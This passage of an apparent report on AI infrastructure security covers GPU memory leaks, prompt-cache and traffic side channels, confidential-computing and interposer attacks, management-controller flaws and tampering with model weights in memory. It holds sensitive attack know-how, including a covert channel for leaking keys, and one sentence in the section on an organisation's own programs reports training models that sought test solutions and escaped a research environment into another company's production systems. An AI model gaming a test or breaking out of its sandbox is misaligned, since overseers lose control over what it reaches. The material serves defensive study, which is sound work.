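The tests have important limits. SemiAnalysis, the analysts' employer, sells research and rates the same providers. It doesn't name most of the providers with serious problems, so outsiders can't check the findings. The analysts looked only for known flaws and mistakes, and they don't say how many of the 25 providers had each problem. The results show that such failures happen at companies with important customers, but not how common they are.

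### Clearing machines and chips

Before a provider gives a server to a new customer, it should erase the disks and reinstall the software. Nanos and colleagues found that some providers had not automated this work and reused machines without setting them up from scratch. Even reinstalling the operating system leaves the firmware unchanged on the separate computer inside some network cards.

If tenants take turns on one GPU, its memory also needs clearing, far more often than a server's disks. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals. GPU programs keep the numbers they are working on in local memory, a small, fast memory on the chip. On some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, nothing erased this memory between programs. An attacker could run a program that read the local memory before writing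 to it, and so collect what the previous program left there.

One AMD graphics card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a program, which added up to about 181 megabytes for each question to a language model with seven billion weights. The leaked data included the numbers that went into the model's last layer. Because the model's weights were public, Sorensen and Khlaaf could run that layer themselves and reconstruct the answer with high precision. The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU and know which model the victim was using. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not see the leak on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD announced a mode that clears the memory, but left it off by default.

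### Shared prompt caches

A side channel reveals information through timing, power use or traffic patterns instead of through the data itself. The key-value cache can create one because, when two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can reuse the cached results for the shared part, and the first token of the second answer arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the first token. A short wait suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

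Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford measured these delays in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They found caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. After they reported the problem, several providers changed how their caches worked.

This attack can only confirm a guess, so it works best when there are few possibilities. Suppose an attacker knows the exact wording of a medical form except for the patient's surname. Testing a list of 1,000 surnames takes at most 1,000 requests. If ten words are missing and each could be any of 1,000, there are 10^30 combinations, far too many to try. An attacker who could test one word at a time would need at most 10,000 requests, but many caches match only whole blocks of text. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker can't simply repeat an unclear measurement. Providers can prevent the leak by keeping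 a separate cache for each customer, but then they have to repeat some calculations.

### Encrypted chats

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small encrypted pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. In November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses these patterns to guess the topic of a conversation. The attacker only has to watch the traffic, as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network might, so separating customers in the data centre does not prevent the attack.

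McDonald and Bar Or trained software to recognise conversations about money laundering and tested it on 28 language models. Rare topics are hard to spot because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real case. The researchers estimated that, at this rate of one in 10,000, the software could be set for many of the models to flag only conversations about money laundering, but it would then find only 5% to 20% of them.

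Someone who wants to identify a few people for further investigation could still find that useful. But the attacker has to choose the topic in advance and collect example conversations with the same model. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text of varying length to the stream, which disguises the size of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses: random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it.

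### Timing a neighbour's GPU

A tenant with a GPU to itself avoids the problem of data left in the chip's memory, but it may still share other parts of the server with other tenants. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program on one GPU can learn about the work on another. Several GPUs may reach the host's ordinary memory through the same memory controller. When one GPU writes to many different pages of that memory, another GPU has to wait slightly longer to read its own data. The attacker times these reads, without accessing the victim's data.

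The delay seems to come from the IOMMU, which looks up the location of each page. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. Turning it off would be a poor defence, however, because some of the Rowhammer attacks on the host would become possible again.

Their victim was a language model that kept some of its data in the host's memory. The attacker could estimate the length of each answer by measuring how long the model was active. When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, the estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 out of 1, but this fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when answer lengths were not fixed. These figures leave out runs in which the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. With the three larger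 models, the full attack worked in six of nine runs, and requests had to be at least a couple of seconds apart.

If a model's refusals are much shorter than its answers, the attacker can also guess whether it refused a question. The results varied widely between models. In the table, 50% accuracy is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy in detecting refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 95.5% in one run |
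| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 65% and 82% in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | No better than guessing in one run; two other runs failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | No usable signal, because the model answered forbidden questions at full length |

Song and colleagues also tried the method on vLLM with an extension that moves its key-value cache to the host's memory, a setup that companies use for real services. They could not detect any activity, even with 48 requests running at once. This is probably because the software writes to the host's memory in short bursts, which keeps the average traffic too low to cause a measurable delay. The attack is therefore more dangerous to tenants who run large models on too few GPUs than to those who use this setup.

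Two programs can also use the delay to communicate in secret. Malicious code inside a company's system could send out a password this way even if it had no network access. At 20 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds. The researchers sent 512 bits without an error. By the rule of three, the error rate should be below 3/512, or about 0.6%, but three later transmissions at the same speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. The rule holds only if conditions stay the same, and conditions on a shared server often change.

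Providers can nearly eliminate the signal by putting tenants on separate memory controllers. In one test, a victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 billionths of a second when the two shared a controller, and by 0.3 billionths when they did not. Separating tenants this way works only in servers with more than one controller, and it restricts which customers a provider can place together.

Processors have side channels too, and vendors can misjudge which products have them. AMD disclosed two timing flaws in 2025 and said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to them. In 2026 it corrected this and disclosed a third flaw. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines on the affected servers. Inside a virtual machine, one program might still be able to infer another's data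 until the customer installs a patch and then stops and restarts the machine. Rebooting the operating system is not enough. Neither AMD nor Google has reported any attacks.

### An organisation's own programs

Providers design most of these barriers to keep customers apart, and the barriers inside a single customer's cluster are often weaker. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the servers ran no firewall, and one of the provider's keys gave full control of all of them. Such a setup relies on an organisation's own workloads not being hostile. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was training were looking for the solutions to a test when they got out of its research environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

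Vercel, by contrast, treats all the code it runs as hostile, even code that already has full control of the kernel inside its virtual machine, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Vercel enforces its network rules on the host, where the code cannot change them. The host can also add passwords to outgoing requests, so the passwords never enter the virtual machine. An organisation could isolate its own AI agents in the same way, but it would still need to patch the host promptly, because PwnEscape affected Vercel's system.

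## Whether hardware can protect data from the machine's operator

The barriers between tenants protect customers from one another, but not from the provider. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the server, including any prompts and model weights stored there. Encrypting data on disk or in transit does not prevent this, because ordinary software has to decrypt data before computing with it.

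A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Vendors call this confidential computing, and all the major cloud providers now sell it, according to *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (Singh, 2026).

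In theory, customers could avoid trusting the chip by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put the slowdown at up to 10,000 times compared with ordinary computing, so an answer that now takes one second could take almost three hours.

### From encrypted memory to a released key

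An AI company may want to run its model on a rented server without letting the provider copy the weights. It can upload the weights encrypted and keep the key. The server then starts a confidential virtual machine, which the hardware protects from the hypervisor. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The processor gives each confidential virtual machine a temporary encryption key that the hypervisor never receives. An encryption engine inside the processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The hardware also has to stop the hypervisor from overwriting the memory or swapping parts of it. AMD's processors do this by checking every memory access against the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page.

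Disks and network cards stay outside the protected area. The virtual machine encrypts the data it sends them and places it in shared memory for them to retrieve. This isn't enough for a GPU, which has to compute with the data rather than just store or transmit it.

The company still has to verify that the server is protecting its virtual machine, since a dishonest provider could start an ordinary one and lie about it. It does this through attestation, a signed report that proves what the hardware is and what it is running. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor records a hash of its software, called a measurement, and signs a report containing it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The company checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expected, and checks the firmware's version numbers. It sends the decryption key for the weights only after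 these checks pass.

A valid attestation report doesn't show where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a customer verify a legitimate server and then silently divert the customer's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp.

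### Nvidia's version

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the virtual machine must be protected because it holds all the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and can configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

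At start-up, Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine establishes a shared secret with a small control processor on the GPU. Both derive keys from it to encrypt the data and commands that pass between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU produces its own attestation report, which relies on an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture.

Data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on it. That memory is in the same package as the GPU, under dense wiring, and trying to tap it would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the newer Blackwell chips encrypt includes only copies between processor and GPU, commands, and traffic between GPUs.

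Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because Nvidia publishes few details. Gu and colleagues had to work out the system's design by intercepting messages between its parts and reading patents. They found that a talk about the system and Nvidia's patents differed on which component of the GPU handles attestation.

The main change in Blackwell is that its chips can encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs, so one confidential virtual machine can spread a model over eight GPUs. The server that Gu and colleagues tested had eight H100s, but a confidential virtual machine could use only one of them, which has far too little memory for the largest models. The table shows how much confidential mode reduces throughput.

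| Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| H100, generating answers | 4–8% |
| One B200 (Blackwell), generating answers, well configured | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, generating answers, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, generating answers, well configured | About 3% |
| One B200, generating answers, with unmodified serving software | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

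The H100 figure is only roughly comparable with the others because Chrapek and colleagues used different models. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's arithmetic is just as fast in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from communication, since each submission of work from the processor to the GPU takes at least 12 millionths of a second longer. In one test, generating a token required 181 submissions and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the software combined all the work into one submission, confidential mode was only 4% slower.

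Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. With this slowdown, a 54-day run like Llama 3's would take about a week longer, though the study did not include training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds.

### Reading keys from encrypted memory

Ordinary server memory is much easier to tap than a GPU's because it sits on removable modules. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

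The attack worked without breaking the encryption, because the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program keeps a number from 0 to 15 at a fixed address, only 16 ciphertexts can appear there. An observer who once sees the program store all 16 numbers in a known order can match each ciphertext to its number, and from then on can read the number without the key.

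Programs that create digital signatures can leak their secrets this way. ECDSA, a common signature method, uses a new secret number k for every signature. The program processes k a few bits at a time and uses those bits to choose an entry from a small table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k requires 64 choices. The researchers recovered k by recording what each table entry looked like when encrypted and then recognising each one the program chose.

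The signature contains two public numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message and d is the private key, then

s = (h + r × d) / k

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. Someone who knows k can solve for the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

The researchers needed only one signature to extract the key on which all of a fully updated Intel server's attestation depends. They could then use that key to sign false reports on any computer, even one without a TEE.

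The researchers also used the stolen Intel key to defeat Nvidia's protection without breaking into a GPU. They forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The two reports passed the check, and the AI workload ran without any protection.

AMD's newest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. The feature does not protect against someone who taps the wires, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on these processors too.

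The attack requires changing the operating system as well as installing the interposer. The interposer covers one memory channel, while Intel's TEEs need a server with at least 16, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. The machine's operator could do this, but someone with only physical access could not.

### Older and newer interposers

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks before TEE.fail, used interposers on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap also built a dictionary of ciphertexts. Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which let the attacker interfere with data as well as read it. The redesigned DDR5 memory in newer servers makes this method impractical, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another way to interfere with data.

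An interposer can make a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly, because the encryption doesn't check whether data is current. Parts for one device cost $159, excluding labour and development. Someone needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, to install it. The rest of the attack runs in software and requires control of the hypervisor.

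On an Intel server, the researchers used old data to corrupt the page tables of a virtual machine they controlled, so that it could reach any address in memory. They then switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its contents. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked normal. They also gave a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel offers a stronger mode of memory protection that would stop the attack on the victim but not the forged measurement.

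### Software attacks on AMD's processors

In 2026, researchers also published at least five attacks on SEV-SNP that need no physical access. All of them require control of the hypervisor, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker who has that control.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | EPYC server chips affected | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hyperthreading switched on | 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Microcode since July 2025 |
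| Fabricked | Control of the motherboard's firmware | 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Firmware since late 2025 |
| Staleus | Nothing | 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Firmware since late 2025 |
| Mior | Control of the motherboard's firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | Shown on a 9005-series chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips possibly affected | Security firmware dated August 2026; full platform firmware planned for December |
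| Skyfall | Nothing for leftover data; a way to pause the victim for chosen secrets | EPYC chips in laboratory tests | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

Fabricked, Mior and Staleus all exploit AMD's wrong assumption that less trusted software could not redirect the security processor's reads and writes or change what they returned. AMD's design relies on this small processor inside the main chip to set up the Reverse Map Table and sign attestation reports. Its reads and writes travel over connections that the less trusted software helps to configure.

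In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe an attack in which the motherboard's firmware changes the routing so that the security processor's writes never reach the table. They found that the routing rules for main memory were locked, but the rules for devices were not and took priority. With the table incomplete, the hypervisor could switch a customer's virtual machine into debug mode, read and change its memory, and forge its attestation report. AMD's threat model explicitly treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted, so it covers this attack.

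Mior redirects the writes and reads to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The security processor apparently reads values back to check them, and the card returns the values the processor expects. Start-up then finishes without an error. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers' method of reading and changing a virtual machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked.

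*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that works without changing the routing. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, so main memory may briefly hold an older version. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that made the security processor ignore the caches. The hypervisor could then give it outdated data or overwrite what it had just written, and so forge the record of whether a virtual machine allows debugging.

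StackWarp and Skyfall exploit a different assumption, that a processor core isolates a confidential virtual machine's internal state. With hyperthreading, one core runs two programs at once, and they share some of its circuits. One of these circuits helps track the stack pointer, the address of the memory where a program stores temporary data and the place to return to after finishing a task. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hypervisor could flip an undocumented setting to shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine running on the other half of the core. This let an attacker choose how the virtual machine's programs went wrong. The researchers used it to log in without a valid password, gain administrator rights and recover a private key.

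In the Skyfall attack, a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then, the core has loaded part of the virtual machine's saved state into a cache, and this data stays there after the failure. The hypervisor can read it through a group of timing flaws that AMD disclosed in 2025. *SKYFALL* attributes the attack partly to gaps in AMD's earlier fixes. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but they had altered the test machine to pause when the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to step through the virtual machine until that moment.

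AMD gave some of these flaws modest severity scores. *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system, and *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked 5.9. Scores are lower when an attack requires administrator rights, which makes sense for most software but not for a product meant to resist the administrator. AMD also scored both flaws as causing no loss of confidentiality, although one exposed a private key and the other exposed a virtual machine's whole memory.

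AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* states that exploiting Staleus depends on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate. Their result is the better evidence because it comes from a working demonstration. AMD may have assessed an earlier version of the attack, since its bulletin cites their report under a different title and describes lost data instead of a forged record.

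These findings do not show that Intel's TDX is safer against software attacks. Schlüter and colleagues gave up on examining how Intel checks the same kind of routing because the mechanism is secret and undocumented. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no separate security processor of this kind, but other researchers have found flaws in TDX.

### The vendors' case

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposer attacks work. Intel's announcement about one of them, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cites a table in the SEV-SNP technical paper that excludes such attacks, and AMD plans no fix. AMD took the same position a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM.

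There are good arguments for this position. AMD published its exclusion years before these attacks, so customers could have known about it. Data centres also have guards and locked racks, and a chip cannot protect a whole server from someone who can take it apart. A reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out that such protection would require tamper-resistant hardware, like that in the devices banks and others use to store keys. Even without such hardware, a TEE protects data from malicious software elsewhere on the machine, which is probably a more common danger than a technician with an interposer.

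Stronger encryption would also limit how much memory a TEE can protect. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but according to Chuang and colleagues it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger guarantees to reach a terabyte, and the 405-billion-weight model in vLLM's example would fill most of that. Intel has said that it cannot change the encryption in existing chips with an update.

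AMD fixes flaws that fall within its threat model, often before they become public. It released the first fixes for StackWarp six months before publishing its bulletin, and the first for Fabricked more than four months before. It has also fixed a flaw it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and lists updates for it as an additional layer of defence. AMD could fix that flaw in firmware, so the limits of existing hardware may explain its refusal to fix other out-of-scope flaws just as well as its threat model does.

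### What customers hear

Excluding physical attacks seems to conflict with how others describe the technology. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Gu and colleagues, most of whom work for IBM, write that the threat model gives an attacker physical access to the host, and they exclude only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. Inserting an interposer between a memory module and its slot is far simpler than that.

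Asad and Grunseid go further in a paper from June 2026, eight months after TEE.fail. They include someone with physical access among the people who can read an unprotected model, and write that confidential computing "closes this gap."

If physical attacks are out of scope, customers have to trust the cloud provider, or at least its control over its own staff, because the provider owns the building, employs the technicians and decides who may open a server. This conflicts with the usual promise that customers don't have to trust the provider. Intel's and AMD's statements about scope are public, but a customer who reads only the provider's offer may never see them.

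The gap is widest where nobody vouches for the physical security of the building that houses the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home if it presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest member of one such network could extract secrets and profit from them undetected.

### Trusting the building but not the software

A TEE still gives useful protection to a company that trusts its provider's guards and technicians but worries that someone may hack the hypervisor, and on Blackwell it adds little overhead. If the server has all the fixes, memory encryption and access control should keep out an intruder who is limited to published attacks.

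The company can partly check this itself. Attestation reports include the versions of the processor's security firmware and microcode, and AMD lists the minimum versions that include the fixes for StackWarp and Fabricked. The company should refuse to release its keys to a server that reports anything older. Researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, discovered StackWarp. To guard against it, CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) also advises operators to consider temporarily switching off hyperthreading for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements.

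Fixes can take a long time because AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, who then release their own updates. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025, and the first fix came out in late November. During those three months, an attacker who knew of the flaw could have forged a report from a fully updated server. A clean report is therefore good evidence against old attacks but weak evidence against undisclosed ones, and researchers found several of those in a single year.

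A trustworthy building doesn't help if the company's data ends up somewhere else. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key with an interposer and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. If the attacker also controls the provider's software, a diversion like the one Sardar's team described could send the company's data to the attacker's server. The company can prevent this by accepting attestation reports only from processors it knows are in the provider's building. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are introducing lists of accepted processors or other location checks.

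Even a working TEE promises nothing about availability, because the operator can always switch the server off.

### Trusting neither

A company that trusts neither the provider's software nor its staff can't rely on the hardware to keep its data secret or to reveal tampering. On current Intel and AMD servers, an operator with an interposer and control of the hypervisor can access protected data and, at least on Intel's, forge the report used to check for tampering. The company couldn't detect this remotely.

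Some protection remains against people with less access. A thief who only steals memory modules or copies a disk gets ciphertext, and a technician who cannot control the server's software cannot carry out TEE.fail or DDRop alone. An operator who wants to cheat also needs someone to open the server, which creates a risk of getting caught. That risk may be enough to deter a large provider with a reputation to lose from stealing an ordinary company's records. It is a much weaker deterrent against stealing model weights, because the parts for an interposer cost $159 and the weights cost billions of dollars to produce.

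De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the person who carries out the attack need not be a criminal or act willingly. A government could compel the provider to grant access, or someone could tamper with the memory modules during delivery. Lists of approved processors do not help in these cases, because the processor is genuine and in the right building. A company concerned about these attacks needs to control who can touch the hardware, which in practice means running its own servers or putting them in tamper-resistant enclosures.

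## Whether firmware and chips are what they claim to be

Even a company that physically secures its own servers relies on others to make them. It assumes that the chips and their firmware are genuine, that nobody has modified them, and that their makers put nothing harmful in them. The operating system is poorly placed to check this because firmware starts first, and some of it runs on separate computers inside the server.

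### The other computers in a server

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's motherboard with its own operating system and network address, as TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains. It runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. Technicians use it to remotely view the server's screen, type on its keyboard, change its start-up settings and install firmware, according to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same, and security software on the main operating system often won't detect this.

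Many AI servers also have a smart network card, or data processing unit (DPU), such as Nvidia's BlueField. It sits between the server and the network, where it can encrypt traffic and block connections. A cloud provider can use it to enforce rules that the customer's operating system cannot override. But the card plugs into the server like a GPU, so it can read and write the server's memory directly unless the IOMMU stops it.

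### Secure boot

Secure boot is supposed to make a computer run only software that its maker, or someone the maker trusts, has approved. Before releasing firmware, the maker computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a private key. When the computer starts, the processor runs a short program that the chip's designers built in permanently. This program checks the firmware's signature against a key whose fingerprint is stored in fuses, tiny links on the chip that the maker blows to record bits permanently. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the bootloader, which then checks the operating system's kernel before loading it. Changing a single bit of the firmware, bootloader or kernel changes its hash, so the program that checks it should refuse to run it.

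One assumption behind this chain is that the private keys stay secret. In 2024 the security company Binarly found hundreds of computer models that relied on a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", whose private half had leaked, so anyone who had it could approve their own software. Another assumption is that approved software is sound. A signature shows only who approved a program, so an attacker may be able to install an old, validly signed version with a known vulnerability. Secure boot also checks software only at start-up. On the main processor, it usually doesn't cover the BMC or the network card, which need chains of their own.

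Firmware is stored in memory chips on the motherboard and the cards. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disk but not those chips. Even a firmware update may not remove malicious firmware, because the firmware already on the device often installs the update, and a malicious version can falsely report that it did.

In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that a change to a rented server's firmware could survive into the next customer's rental. In an attack it called Cloudborne, its researchers rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the firmware of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), added a BMC user account and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the changed bit was still there. A hostile customer could have left malicious code in the firmware instead. IBM responded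 by reinstalling the BMC firmware between customers.

### Eighteen flaws in a management controller

Attackers have also used BMC flaws outside laboratories. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085 in BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. The firmware let the server it managed connect over an internal link without logging in, but it identified the server's requests by an address that the sender could fake. An outsider could therefore pose as the server and take control. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025, it became the first BMC flaw on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA did not describe the attacks.

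Nvidia's security researchers had already studied AMI's firmware, which some of Nvidia's own servers use. They had no source code, so they reverse engineered a copy of the firmware. They found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

One flaw revealed usernames through timing. The BMC compared a submitted username with the real one letter by letter and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with more correct letters at the start took slightly longer to reject. Finding an eight-letter name therefore took at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, plus repeats to average out noise in the timing. An attacker who knew a valid username could then get the BMC to send a hash computed from that user's password without logging in, and test likely passwords against it on another computer.

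Other flaws were simpler. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. An undocumented function let anyone with a BMC login read and change the memory of one of the firmware's main programs. Another flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt, without a password. The researchers found that exploit easy to write because the firmware lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, such as placing programs at unpredictable addresses in memory.

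Nvidia's team used its control of the BMC to take over the server. They changed the server's start-up options and got a command line on the main operating system without a password. Secure boot was already off on that machine, but the team confirmed that the BMC could also turn it off by writing to the chip that stores the server's start-up settings. Secure boot on the main processor therefore relies on the BMC being trustworthy, even though it does not check the BMC.

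AMI patched the flaws. Nvidia advises operators to install BMC updates quickly and to keep BMCs on an isolated network unreachable from the internet. Many operators leave their BMCs exposed to the internet anyway. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) describes a scan that found 36,872 management interfaces on the public internet, about two-thirds of which gave out password hashes. That weakness dates from 2013 and comes from the management standard, so even BMCs that implement the standard correctly have it.

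The security company runZero counted about 86,000 exposed BMCs in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, but the count doesn't show how many of those machines run AI. runZero also disclosed more than a dozen new flaws. Its *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from Dell, HPE, Supermicro, AMI and others, along with the open-source OpenBMC. Because the flaws affect most of the large manufacturers, an operator can't avoid them by switching brands.

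### Who counts as the administrator

Nanos and colleagues found that the default mode of BlueField cards trusts the server's administrator. In this mode the administrator, who on a rented server is often the customer, can install new software on the card from the server. No patch will fix this, because the problem comes from a difference in threat models.

Nvidia promotes BlueField as running in its own trusted domain, isolated from the server, but that description fits the stricter zero-trust mode much better than the default. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), written for experienced administrators, explains how to set up zero-trust mode on rented-out servers, but a provider that never reads such a guide will get the default.

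In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael present a way around the BlueField-3's secure boot, which should limit what a customer can install on the card. They used it to build what they call the first known bootkit for a DPU, malicious software that loads before the card's operating system, and then attacked the server's memory from the card. If a customer could install such a bootkit from a rented server, it might still be there when the next customer arrived. The provider could prevent this by using the stricter mode and reinstalling the card's software between customers.

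### Changing a model's answers from below

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed that someone with this kind of access could change an AI model's answers by altering its weights while it was running. The researchers made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the attack took less than a minute and that users saw no sign of it.

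Operators can check a model's file against a known hash before loading it, but Eclypsium's attack came after that check. In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium points out that a component with enough privileges can change the weights once they are in memory. Rowhammer can also alter weights in memory. The GPUHammer experiment produced useless models this way, but a subtly biased model would be much harder for an operator to spot. An operator could keep rechecking the weights in memory, but an intruder who controls the server's memory could alter the checking program too.

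The attack requires substantial access. According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage, the attacker needs control of the DPU or the BMC, and certain protective settings have to be off. Someone with this access could also steal the weights or read users' conversations. To work out which weights to change, the attacker would presumably need a copy of the model beforehand, which is easy to get if the model is public. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the server's main operating system and drivers as the easiest target, so an attacker may not need to compromise the firmware at all.

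Nvidia replied that the industry already knows of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium says that how well security controls work depends on how operators configure and use them. Both can be true, because Nvidia is probably referring at least partly to the IOMMU, which is off on some servers. In Nvidia's own BMC study, the researchers changed the server's start-up options from the BMC, and Linux has a start-up option that turns the IOMMU off. An attacker who controls the BMC might therefore be able to turn off the IOMMU first, though this would require a restart that the operator could notice.

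Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that checks the firmware and components of AI servers. It joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups in December 2025, and Nvidia was its partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Nvidia's involvement makes it less likely that the attack rests on a misunderstanding of its hardware. Two outside hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN also considered them credible. The demonstration is good evidence that control of a server's lower layers is enough to steer a model's answers, but it provides little evidence of how often attackers could get that control.

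### Why reading the source code is not enough

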